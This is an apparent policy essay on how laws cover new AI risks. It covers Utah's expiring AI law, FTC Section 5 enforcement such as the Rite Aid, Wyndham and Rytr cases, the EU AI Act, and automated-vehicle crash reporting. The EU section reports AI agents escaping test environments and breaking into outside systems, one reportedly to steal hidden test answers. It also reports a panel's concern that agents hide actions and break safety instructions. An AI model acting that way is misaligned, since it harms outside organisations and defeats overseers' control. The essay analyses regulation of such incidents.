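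Jacob Gersen, a law professor, makes the best-known case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators facing a new risk know little about it, and a temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more. A mistaken law also does less harm if it is temporary, because it ends unless legislators vote to continue it. Gersen concludes that legislatures should at least weakly prefer temporary laws when responding to newly recognised risks.

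The argument assumes that legislators will learn something before the expiry date and use it. Congress's routine renewals of the temporary fentanyl ban show that they may not. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of expiring tax provisions, Rebecca Kysar argues that repeated deadlines also benefit lobbyists and the politicians who raise money from them, since each renewal gives the affected industry another reason to pay for access. AI companies would have the same incentive if a law that constrained them came up for renewal every two years.

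Sofia Ranchordás, another legal scholar, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental rules in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). An experimental rule departs from the normal law for a limited group and period, and an evaluation then helps lawmakers decide whether to apply it to everyone. Utah's prescription trials are close to this model. Critics usually object that such rules treat similar companies unequally and make the law harder to predict. Ranchordás argues that lawmakers can largely answer these objections with objective selection criteria, a fixed end date and a serious evaluation. Utah publishes its agreements and limits their length, but the Office can extend them or end them for any reason, so participants have less certainty than she recommends.

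### Why an expiry date cannot cover a new risk

A sunset clause sets a deadline for legislators to vote, but it doesn't require them to consider harms the law missed. They can renew the old text with a new date, as Utah did in 2025, and the law still won't cover those harms. The clause also doesn't address harms that appear between expiry dates. If a dangerous new product had reached Utah in June 2025, the next expiry date would have been more than two years away, and the legislature would have needed an ordinary bill to deal with it sooner.

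Renewal can also fail when hardly anyone opposes the law. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks. One senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed at the end of the month. Officials lost the power to inspect the plants, although the danger had not changed.

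Utah has limited this risk by applying the expiry date to the Office instead of to the duties that protect consumers. If legislators do not renew the chapter before 1 July 2027, the state will lose its AI research programme and the legal basis for its trials, but the disclosure and chatbot laws will remain. However, both laws take their definition of AI technology from the chapter that would expire. A court could probably work out what the legislature meant, but a chatbot company facing a fine could argue that the definition had lapsed.

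## How the US consumer protection agency applied an old law to data security and AI

Utah's legislators wrote a new statute to cover therapy chatbots, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against new kinds of products under a ban that Congress passed in 1938. The agency has used the ban against companies with poor data security since 2002, and more recently against companies that misuse AI, without waiting for a new law on either subject. In December 2025 it cancelled one of its own AI orders, also without a new law.

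### What the ban covers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if what a company says or leaves out is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A practice that harms people can be unfair even if the company never promised them anything.

The word "unfair" has long resisted precise definition, as Averitt (2024) notes in *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement*. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. A *Washington Post* editorial mocked it as a "great national nanny", and Congress restricted its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. The FTC then published three tests for unfair injury in 1980, and Congress wrote them into the Act in 1994. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce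 and Trade*, a practice is unfair only if:

- it causes consumers substantial injury, or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury; and
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC may use public policy as supporting evidence but not as its main reason.

### How the test applies to faulty facial recognition

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used cameras to look for people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. The system compared shoppers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and alerted staff to apparent matches. In a December 2023 court complaint, the FTC (2023) said that staff recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, and that one person's database entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. In another case, staff called the police about a Black woman, although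 they described the matching picture as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

| Part of the test | Evidence against Rite Aid | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury | Staff searched, publicly accused or removed innocent shoppers | Embarrassment alone does not normally count |
| Not reasonably avoidable | Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system and told staff not to reveal it | Shoppers who found out could go elsewhere |
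| Not outweighed by benefits | Accuracy tests and better training would have prevented much of the harm | Less theft helps keep prices down |

The third part depends on how the agency describes the practice. If the practice is facial recognition in general, its benefits include every theft it prevents. But the FTC objected to Rite Aid running the system without reasonable precautions, so the main benefit to weigh is the money the company saved by skipping them. This makes it much easier to show that the benefits don't outweigh the harm, and it leaves other shops free to use the technology carefully.

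### Data security without a data security law

In June 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly sent an email that revealed the addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders about their medication, many of them users of the antidepressant Prozac. The FTC treated the disclosure as deception because the company had promised to keep such information private, and it announced a settlement seven months later.

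That theory could not cover a company that had promised nothing. In 2005 the FTC alleged that the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club had failed to take reasonable security measures, and that this was unfair in itself. Thieves had used its customers' card details to make fraudulent purchases. By January 2014 the agency had settled 50 data security cases. A typical settlement required the company to run a security programme and pay for outside audits for 20 years.

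Hackers broke into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel group, three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the card details of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham contested the FTC's case against it, arguing that Congress had passed narrower data security laws, on credit reports and children's websites for example, which would have been pointless if Section 5 already covered the subject. Tobacco companies had defeated the FDA with a similar argument in Brown & Williamson. But in FTC v. Wyndham (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected Wyndham's argument because the narrower laws added duties and powers that Section 5 did not contain.

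Wyndham also argued that it had not been told what security the law required. The court held that the company needed only fair notice that its conduct could violate the statute, and that it should have recognized that risk after the second break-in at the latest. This was not a close case, because the FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network. The ruling let the lawsuit proceed without deciding whether Wyndham had broken the law, and the parties settled that December without a fine.

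The agency did worse against LabMD, a small medical laboratory. A file-sharing program on an office computer had given outsiders access to a file with details of about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order in 2018. The court assumed that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, but the order did not forbid any specific conduct, so a judge could not tell whether LabMD had obeyed it.

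The LabMD ruling therefore limited how the FTC can write its orders but left the range of subjects they can cover largely unchanged. The agency responded with more specific orders that required measures such as staff training, access controls and encryption. The laboratory had stopped testing in 2014, before the ruling, and blamed the investigation.

### Whether settlements tell other companies what to do

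Most companies settle because fighting costs more, so courts rarely test the FTC's theories. Critics call settlements a poor guide for other companies because they are private bargains based on unproven allegations. A firm that misjudges what the law requires may face an investigation lasting years.

Law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog defended the system in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), arguing that the settlements work much like court precedents because lawyers study them and advise clients to avoid the same mistakes. The FTC also explains its cases. After the Rite Aid settlement, for example, it published guidance for other businesses on what the chain had failed to do. A detailed rulebook would give more certainty, but a list of security measures written in 2002 would have been of little use by 2015.

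The court in Wyndham thought earlier complaints could help a company, because they describe the failings that led to a case, but it found the settlement orders of little use. By statute, the FTC can seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already condemned in an order against someone else, but since 1994 Congress has excluded settlement orders from this rule.

The defenders are most convincing about familiar failings. After dozens of similar cases, a retailer could hardly claim not to know that it had to protect card numbers. Rite Aid had much less guidance, since the FTC issued its policy statement on facial recognition and other biometric technology in May 2023, almost three years after the chain stopped using its system.

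### The first AI cases

The Rite Aid settlement of December 2023 banned the chain from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms built from them. According to the FTC, the company had at one point adopted software that let staff report a "bad match", but never made sure they did.

The time a broad ban takes to cover a new risk is hard to measure. In one sense Section 5 covered the cameras from the day Rite Aid switched them on, but nobody could be sure of that until the FTC acted. The settlement came 41 months after Reuters revealed the programme in July 2020, and it bound only Rite Aid.

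In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Three involved fairly traditional schemes that promised people business income, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The fifth was against Rytr, a writing tool.

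Except in Rytr, the agency needed no new legal theory, because a false claim about AI is deceptive for the same reason as a false claim about a vitamin pill. The other cases are therefore weak evidence that Section 5 can cover unforeseen harms, but they show that the agency can apply it quickly to a new product when the wrongdoing is familiar.

### The companion chatbot orders

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to provide information about their companion chatbots and the effects on children. The agency used Section 6(b) of the Act, which lets it conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. Holyoak, then a commissioner, had pressed for the study, partly because of reports that employees had warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users.

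A regulator can use an information order to uncover a harm it does not yet understand. Companies cannot simply ignore the order, but it does not require them to change a product. As of early December 2026, almost 15 months later, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the study or brought a case based on it. Such studies can take years. The agency requested data from social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

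Utah's law on mental health chatbots had taken effect four months before the FTC sent its orders. States can also sue under their own consumer protection laws, many of which resemble Section 5. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026, accusing OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Nothing suggests that these suits came out of the FTC's study, but they show that enforcement does not depend only on a federal agency's priorities.

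### How the FTC withdrew the Rytr order

Rytr's subscription service included a tool for writing customer reviews. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool was likely to be used only to deceive people, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The agency published its complaint in September 2024, and its final order 12 weeks later banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews.

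In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency set aside the Rytr order on 22 December. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes this as the agency's first action under the plan.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives both legal and political reasons for dropping its order against Rytr. The 2024 complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew its customers were breaking the law. The agency also now thought the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. On unfairness, it found that the complaint had not adequately alleged injury and that there was no evidence that harm outweighed the benefits. Andrew Ferguson had argued in his 2024 dissent that the complaint's theory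 would also condemn makers of pencils and printers.

The lack of evidence that anyone was hurt is a serious flaw in the original case. The comparison with pencils is less persuasive because Rytr, unlike a pencil maker, had records showing that one customer had written thousands of reviews, and few people have tried that many products. The agency could have looked for published fakes before dropping the order.

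The statute and the facts stayed the same in the year between the two decisions, but the commission's membership changed. The commission had approved the order in December 2024 over dissents from Ferguson and Holyoak. By December 2025 Ferguson was chair, and he and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only sitting members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FTC needed no legislation to extend Section 5 to a new kind of tool, or to withdraw the extension five months after the White House plan.

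Nobody was well placed to contest the withdrawal. Rytr consented to it and waived its right to formal notice. Section 5 lets a company ask a court to review a reopened order that binds it, but does not give that right to the consumers the order protected. The practical loss is probably limited, because a separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, prohibits businesses from buying, selling or posting fake reviews. The withdrawal mainly removed a warning to companies that supply tools for writing such reviews.

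### New uses of the ban in 2026

The agency has since proposed to extend the ban to how developers shape a model's answers. Under a draft policy of 1 July 2026, AI developers probably deceive consumers if they steer answers towards goals that users do not expect, unless they clearly disclose it. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) presents the draft as a response to claims of political bias. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the agency also warned companies that they risk federal enforcement if they alter a model's answers to comply with state laws such as Colorado's.

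In Techdirt, Keith Fentonmiller objects that the draft identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that the Constitution protects a developer's choices about what its chatbot tells people. Seven months earlier, the FTC had faulted the Rytr complaint for a similar lack of evidence. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a draft policy is not a complaint against a particular company and deception does not require proof of injury. But the two documents together give developers little help in predicting the agency's next case.

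The FTC has continued more ordinary enforcement. In August it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026).

The agency also began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. On 14 October, the FTC sent each of them a demand of more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026,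 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is considering a deception case. Such a case would depend on what the companies told customers about safety. Unfairness would be harder to prove if an AI agent attacked another company's computers during a test and no consumer lost anything. The investigation has not yet led to a public complaint or imposed any duty.

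### Where Section 5 stops

Section 5 covers more than any list could, but the injury must fall on consumers. They need not be the company's own customers. The FTC's case against Rytr, for example, concerned people who might read fake reviews. Harm to an election or public debate does not meet the unfairness test unless consumers also suffer a recognisable injury. Section 5 gives the FTC no authority over banks, airlines and some other businesses, and generally none over government bodies, so a police force could use the same faulty facial recognition as Rite Aid without breaking it.

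The injury must also have happened or be likely, so the ban is poorly suited to preventing a disaster that experts consider possible but improbable, however many people it might kill. For example, a regulator worried that a model could help people make biological weapons would struggle to prove that injury was likely before anyone had misused the model.

First violations seldom lead to fines. The statute mainly reserves civil penalties for companies that break an existing order or rule. Its text sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $50,000. The Supreme Court made refunds harder to obtain in 2021 by ruling that the FTC could not use its usual route to court to recover consumers' money. Companies such as DoNotPay have agreed to pay in settlements, but the sums are often small.

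Penalties for a second violation can be very large. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order. Rite Aid had also broken an earlier order, a 2010 data security settlement, but it was bankrupt when the FTC sued, and its settlement included no fine.

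## The EU AI Office and the AI agents that left their test environments

The FTC would struggle to use its ban against a disaster that has not happened yet. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for large-scale dangers in advance, including losing control of a model. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, is questioning both companies, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model still in testing.

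### What happened during the tests

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, they did it to cheat on the test by stealing the hidden answers. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 1 October the company said it had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems.

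Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 earlier test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to a total of three outside organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, studied the Hugging Face breach. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel saw the immediate lesson as OpenAI's failure to attend to basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss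 of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

The AI Act covers both explanations by requiring developers of the most capable models to keep those models secure and to assess the risks from the models' own behaviour.

In a speech on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also mentioned similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some of the agents had attacked European companies and websites.

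### How the Act identifies the most capable models

The Act defines systemic risk by general criteria, without naming any particular danger. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products other companies build on those models. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

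*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that this definition builds uncertainty about AI into the law instead of resolving it. That is a fair criticism from a developer's point of view, since nobody can list everything the definition covers. But if someone could, the definition would have the same gaps as the high-risk list.

A model belongs in the systemic-risk group if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can try to rebut this presumption by showing that the model does not pose systemic risks.

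The Commission can also place a model in the group by decision, even if its training used less computing power. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, according to the text of Article 51 in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. The criteria for a decision include the model's size, training data, results on standard tests and number of business users.

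After six months, a developer that disagrees can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new and detailed reasons, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by Hannes Snellman. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the group, leaving out trade secrets.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act if it goes out of date, which partly addresses the worry that computing power will become a poor guide to danger. It can lower the threshold, or keep it and designate a single unusually capable small model. It does not have to show that the model belongs to one of the high-risk list's eight areas.

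The panel can also send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. But its experts must first notice the problem, and they depend largely on what developers publish or tell the AI Office.

The duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on. But the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require corrections and restrict a model's availability, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

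The AI Office is small for this job. It had 145 staff in July, 38 of them on its AI safety team, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the 2027 budget.

### Four named risks and a process for finding others

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers more detailed instructions than the AI Act's requirement to assess "systemic risk", so they don't have to guess what to test for. Signing is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act in other ways, but signatories can use the Code to show that they meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

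Every developer that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks for each of its systemic-risk models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence, which means help with or automation of cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe these as a mandatory minimum. Signatories must also look for other risks by the following process:

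1. The developer lists the ways its model could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, based on what the model can do and how people are likely to use it.
2. It checks each item on the list against the Act's criteria for a systemic risk.
3. It assesses any risk that meets the criteria in the same way as the four compulsory ones, using tests, scenarios and estimates of the possible harm.
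4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for further improvements in AI.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The tests must be open-ended enough to reveal abilities nobody was looking for. Developers must also test models with the tools that turn them into agents, since a model that answers single questions harmlessly may behave differently when it can take a long series of actions.

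The developer alone decides whether another risk counts as systemic. The AI Office can read the reasoning in the safety report that a signatory must send it, and can now demand more evidence. It could also argue that a developer has broken the Act by ignoring an obvious systemic risk. But the Commission has no quick way to add a fifth risk to the Code for all signatories.

No developer appears to have publicly declared a further systemic risk under the Code by early December 2026, though one may have done so in a confidential report. Companies have little reason to declare one, because each additional risk means more tests, more paperwork and more material that a regulator could use against them, while a competitor that declares nothing avoids all of this.

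A developer could put emotional dependence on chatbots through the process without any change in the law, because the Code mentions public mental health as an example of what a systemic risk could affect. The Commission also seems to expect developers to look beyond the four risks. In August it listed threats to fundamental rights alongside them when it described what developers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

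Three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point to a related weakness in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's (2026) summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. The signatories want the EU to be able to check such claims itself, including figures for computing power and test results.

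Addressing loss of control and cyber offence was already compulsory, so this process was not needed to cover the summer incidents. About a year before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed a document that named these risks.

### Whether the Act applies to a test

The main obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model from the Act before the model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He said its drafters had never imagined agents escaping during tests. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

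Virkkunen takes the opposite view. She said on 9 October that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of these models, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Each side can cite parts of the law in its support.

| Provision | Effect | Side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market | Developers |
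| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model | Developers |
| Article 52 | Makes a developer notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold | Commission |
| Article 55 | Makes a developer assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use | Commission |

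The definition in Article 3(63) may be a bigger problem for the AI Office than the better-known exemption. If it excludes unreleased models, none of the duties for general-purpose AI models apply to them. But a developer can know long before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, and it would be odd to require notification about a model the law does not yet cover. The word "development" in Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, would also have little effect if every duty began at release.

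One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as starting at release but covering earlier risks, so a developer putting a model on sale would have to account for dangers created during development. This reading gives every provision some meaning, but it would never cover a model that didn't go on sale, however much damage the model did in testing.

In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary updated in May 2026, Pistillo (2025) examines the arguments for applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally, and considers the question open. One argument relies on a provision that extends the Act to foreign companies when their AI system's output is used in the EU. This might cover an agent in California that acts on computers in Europe, although the victim of a cyberattack does not "use" the agent's output in any ordinary sense. The provision also concerns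 AI systems rather than the models to which the systemic-risk duties apply.

Pistillo's arguments apply better to a model that employees use for real work than to one being tested. They still matter because developers often use new models internally for weeks or months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The Act separately excludes models built and used solely for scientific research, but a company would struggle to argue that this exclusion covers a model it plans to sell.

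A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower argument than Virkkunen's. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but Article 2(8) does not mention effects. Whether it applies depends on what the company was doing and whether the model was on the market yet. The official's approach would also make the duty to assess risks a strange one. Developers must assess risks so that they can prevent harm, yet for an unreleased model the Commission would enforce that duty only after the developer had failed to prevent it.

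The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception probably won't help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to leave the test environment.

The facts may help the Commission more than any of these arguments. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models went on sale in the EU, but some may have happened later. Faisal names Claude Opus 4.7 as one of the three Anthropic models involved, and Pistillo's commentary shows that Anthropic had released that model by the start of June. The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If either company tested a model after releasing it, the exemption for testing before release would not cover that test. The Commission can demand the relevant dates from the companies.

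Scannell's reading of the law is more natural for a model that was not yet on the market. The Commission has a better case if it can find fault with how a developer managed the risks of models already on sale, for example if the developer tested those models with the same weak safeguards. The Commission would then not have to claim a general power over research.

OpenAI may have a further defence because its breach happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission could still act on failures that continued after 2 August.

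According to the Institute for Law & AI, Christoph Winter, who edits a commentary on this part of the Act, said many of its most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and they will probably get the chance if the Commission fines either company.

### From questions to a possible investigation

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. In late August it sent information requests to several leading developers, which it did not name. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office asked whether they ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. The other topics were outside evaluation of the models and how developers monitor their use after release.

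Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer incidents. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

In November the Commission asked the companies for more information. The scientific panel had helped to write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

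The request for every case matters because the public knows mainly about incidents that companies chose to disclose. The panel's experts had warned at the October meeting that many others might be going unreported. The Commission can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, but only if it has a way to detect them.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This view goes further than the official's position in October because it treats the research itself as something a developer must assess. A Commission spokesperson said only that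 the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, it had not opened a formal investigation or found that either company broke the Act.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and a careful regulator would want the facts before starting a case that might end in court. But developers release new models every few weeks. If the Commission takes a year to decide whether a test environment was safe enough, the company will probably have replaced both the model and the environment.

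### Closing the gap

The time to coverage is zero if the Commission is right about the law, because a binding duty to assess loss of control already applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If Scannell is right, the law still does not cover escapes during pre-release testing, almost five months after a well-documented case.

The broad definition of systemic risk worked as its supporters hoped. Nobody had to add autonomous cyberattacks to a list after they happened, and the Code had already turned the definition into specific tests. The uncertainty comes from a limit that lawmakers set to protect research and avoid burdening products that might never reach customers. That limit makes sense for most products, since a prototype usually can't harm anyone outside the laboratory. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act similarly assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when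 a company deploys it. But an agent with internet access may cross those boundaries before anyone has deployed it.

The Commission can change the computing threshold, designate a model or help revise the Code, which makes the rest of the regime flexible. It cannot use those powers to fix this problem, because changing the exemption or the definition of a general-purpose model takes legislation. Lawmakers had finished amending the Act only about two weeks before OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face breach.

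California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The EU could adopt a similar rule for internal use and testing while keeping at least part of its research exemption. If the rule applied only to models above the systemic-risk threshold, it would barely affect university groups and small companies, because few of them can afford to train such a model.

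## Crash reports for automated cars and incident reports for frontier AI

The European Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how often their AI agents had left their test environments. US road safety officials hear about crashes of automated cars within days because they have required companies to report them since 2021. California began requiring incident reports from developers of the most capable AI models in January 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027. Both states define an incident so narrowly that the summer's break-ins may not count.

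### Who reports a crash, and how soon

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order the recall of any vehicle with a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. It does not need a separate rule for each technology, but it must know about the defect. Its older reporting rules were little help with automated cars. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that manufacturers reported only every three months, did not say which cars had automated systems, and could leave out a death if nobody had blamed a defect for it.

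On 29 June 2021 NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which it served on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order needed no new law because Congress had already given the agency the power to make "any person" file reports or answer questions. The companies had to start reporting ten days after they received the order.

The order covers two kinds of technology. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A company must report a serious crash if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The duty begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts.

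NHTSA has since relaxed the deadlines twice, in its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Type of crash | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 1 day if involved, with an update on day 10 | 1 day if involved, with an update on day 10 | 5 days if struck |
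| Air bag inflates, nobody badly hurt | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days, automated driving systems only |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, but not for most minor damage |
| Any other crash with driver assistance | No report | No report | No report |

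The 2025 version exempts a minor crash if the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less, unless the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly form saying so. The 2023 version widened one definition, so that a system counts as engaged if the driver tried to activate it but it did not turn on.

NHTSA (2021) justified its original one-day reporting deadline on the grounds that some crashes might need immediate follow-up. By 2025 it had found that its follow-up often took several days to begin, and that most companies phoned the agency straight away about a notable crash. Staff also had to be available at weekends and on holidays to meet the deadline. NHTSA now estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319.

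Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer testing and advocacy organisation, objected that the new version exempts some crashes and does little about under-reporting. The longer deadline probably does little harm if nobody was reading the reports on the first day. Exempting a type of crash is riskier, because a run of minor crashes can reveal a fault before it kills someone. NHTSA no longer receives a report when a car with driver assistance has to be towed but nobody goes to hospital and no air bag inflates.

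The order lasts three years. The 2023 and 2025 amendments each restarted that period, so the order will end in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. A company that breaks it risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### Why raw crash counts are misleading

Suppose one company reports 100 crashes in a year over 50 million miles of driving, and another reports 20 crashes over two million miles. The first had two crashes per million miles and the second had ten. Readers cannot calculate these rates from NHTSA's reports, because the order does not require companies to report how many cars they have or how far those cars drive.

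Mileage alone would not make the comparison fair. Motorways have fewer junctions and pedestrians than city streets, so a system that drivers use mainly on motorways should crash less often per mile. Companies also differ in what share of their crashes they know about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send it data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

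Even Tesla, whose cars send back a lot of data, misses many crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found that Tesla mostly receives crash data when an air bag or a similar safety device has fired. Air bags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Tesla may also not receive data if the car has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna.

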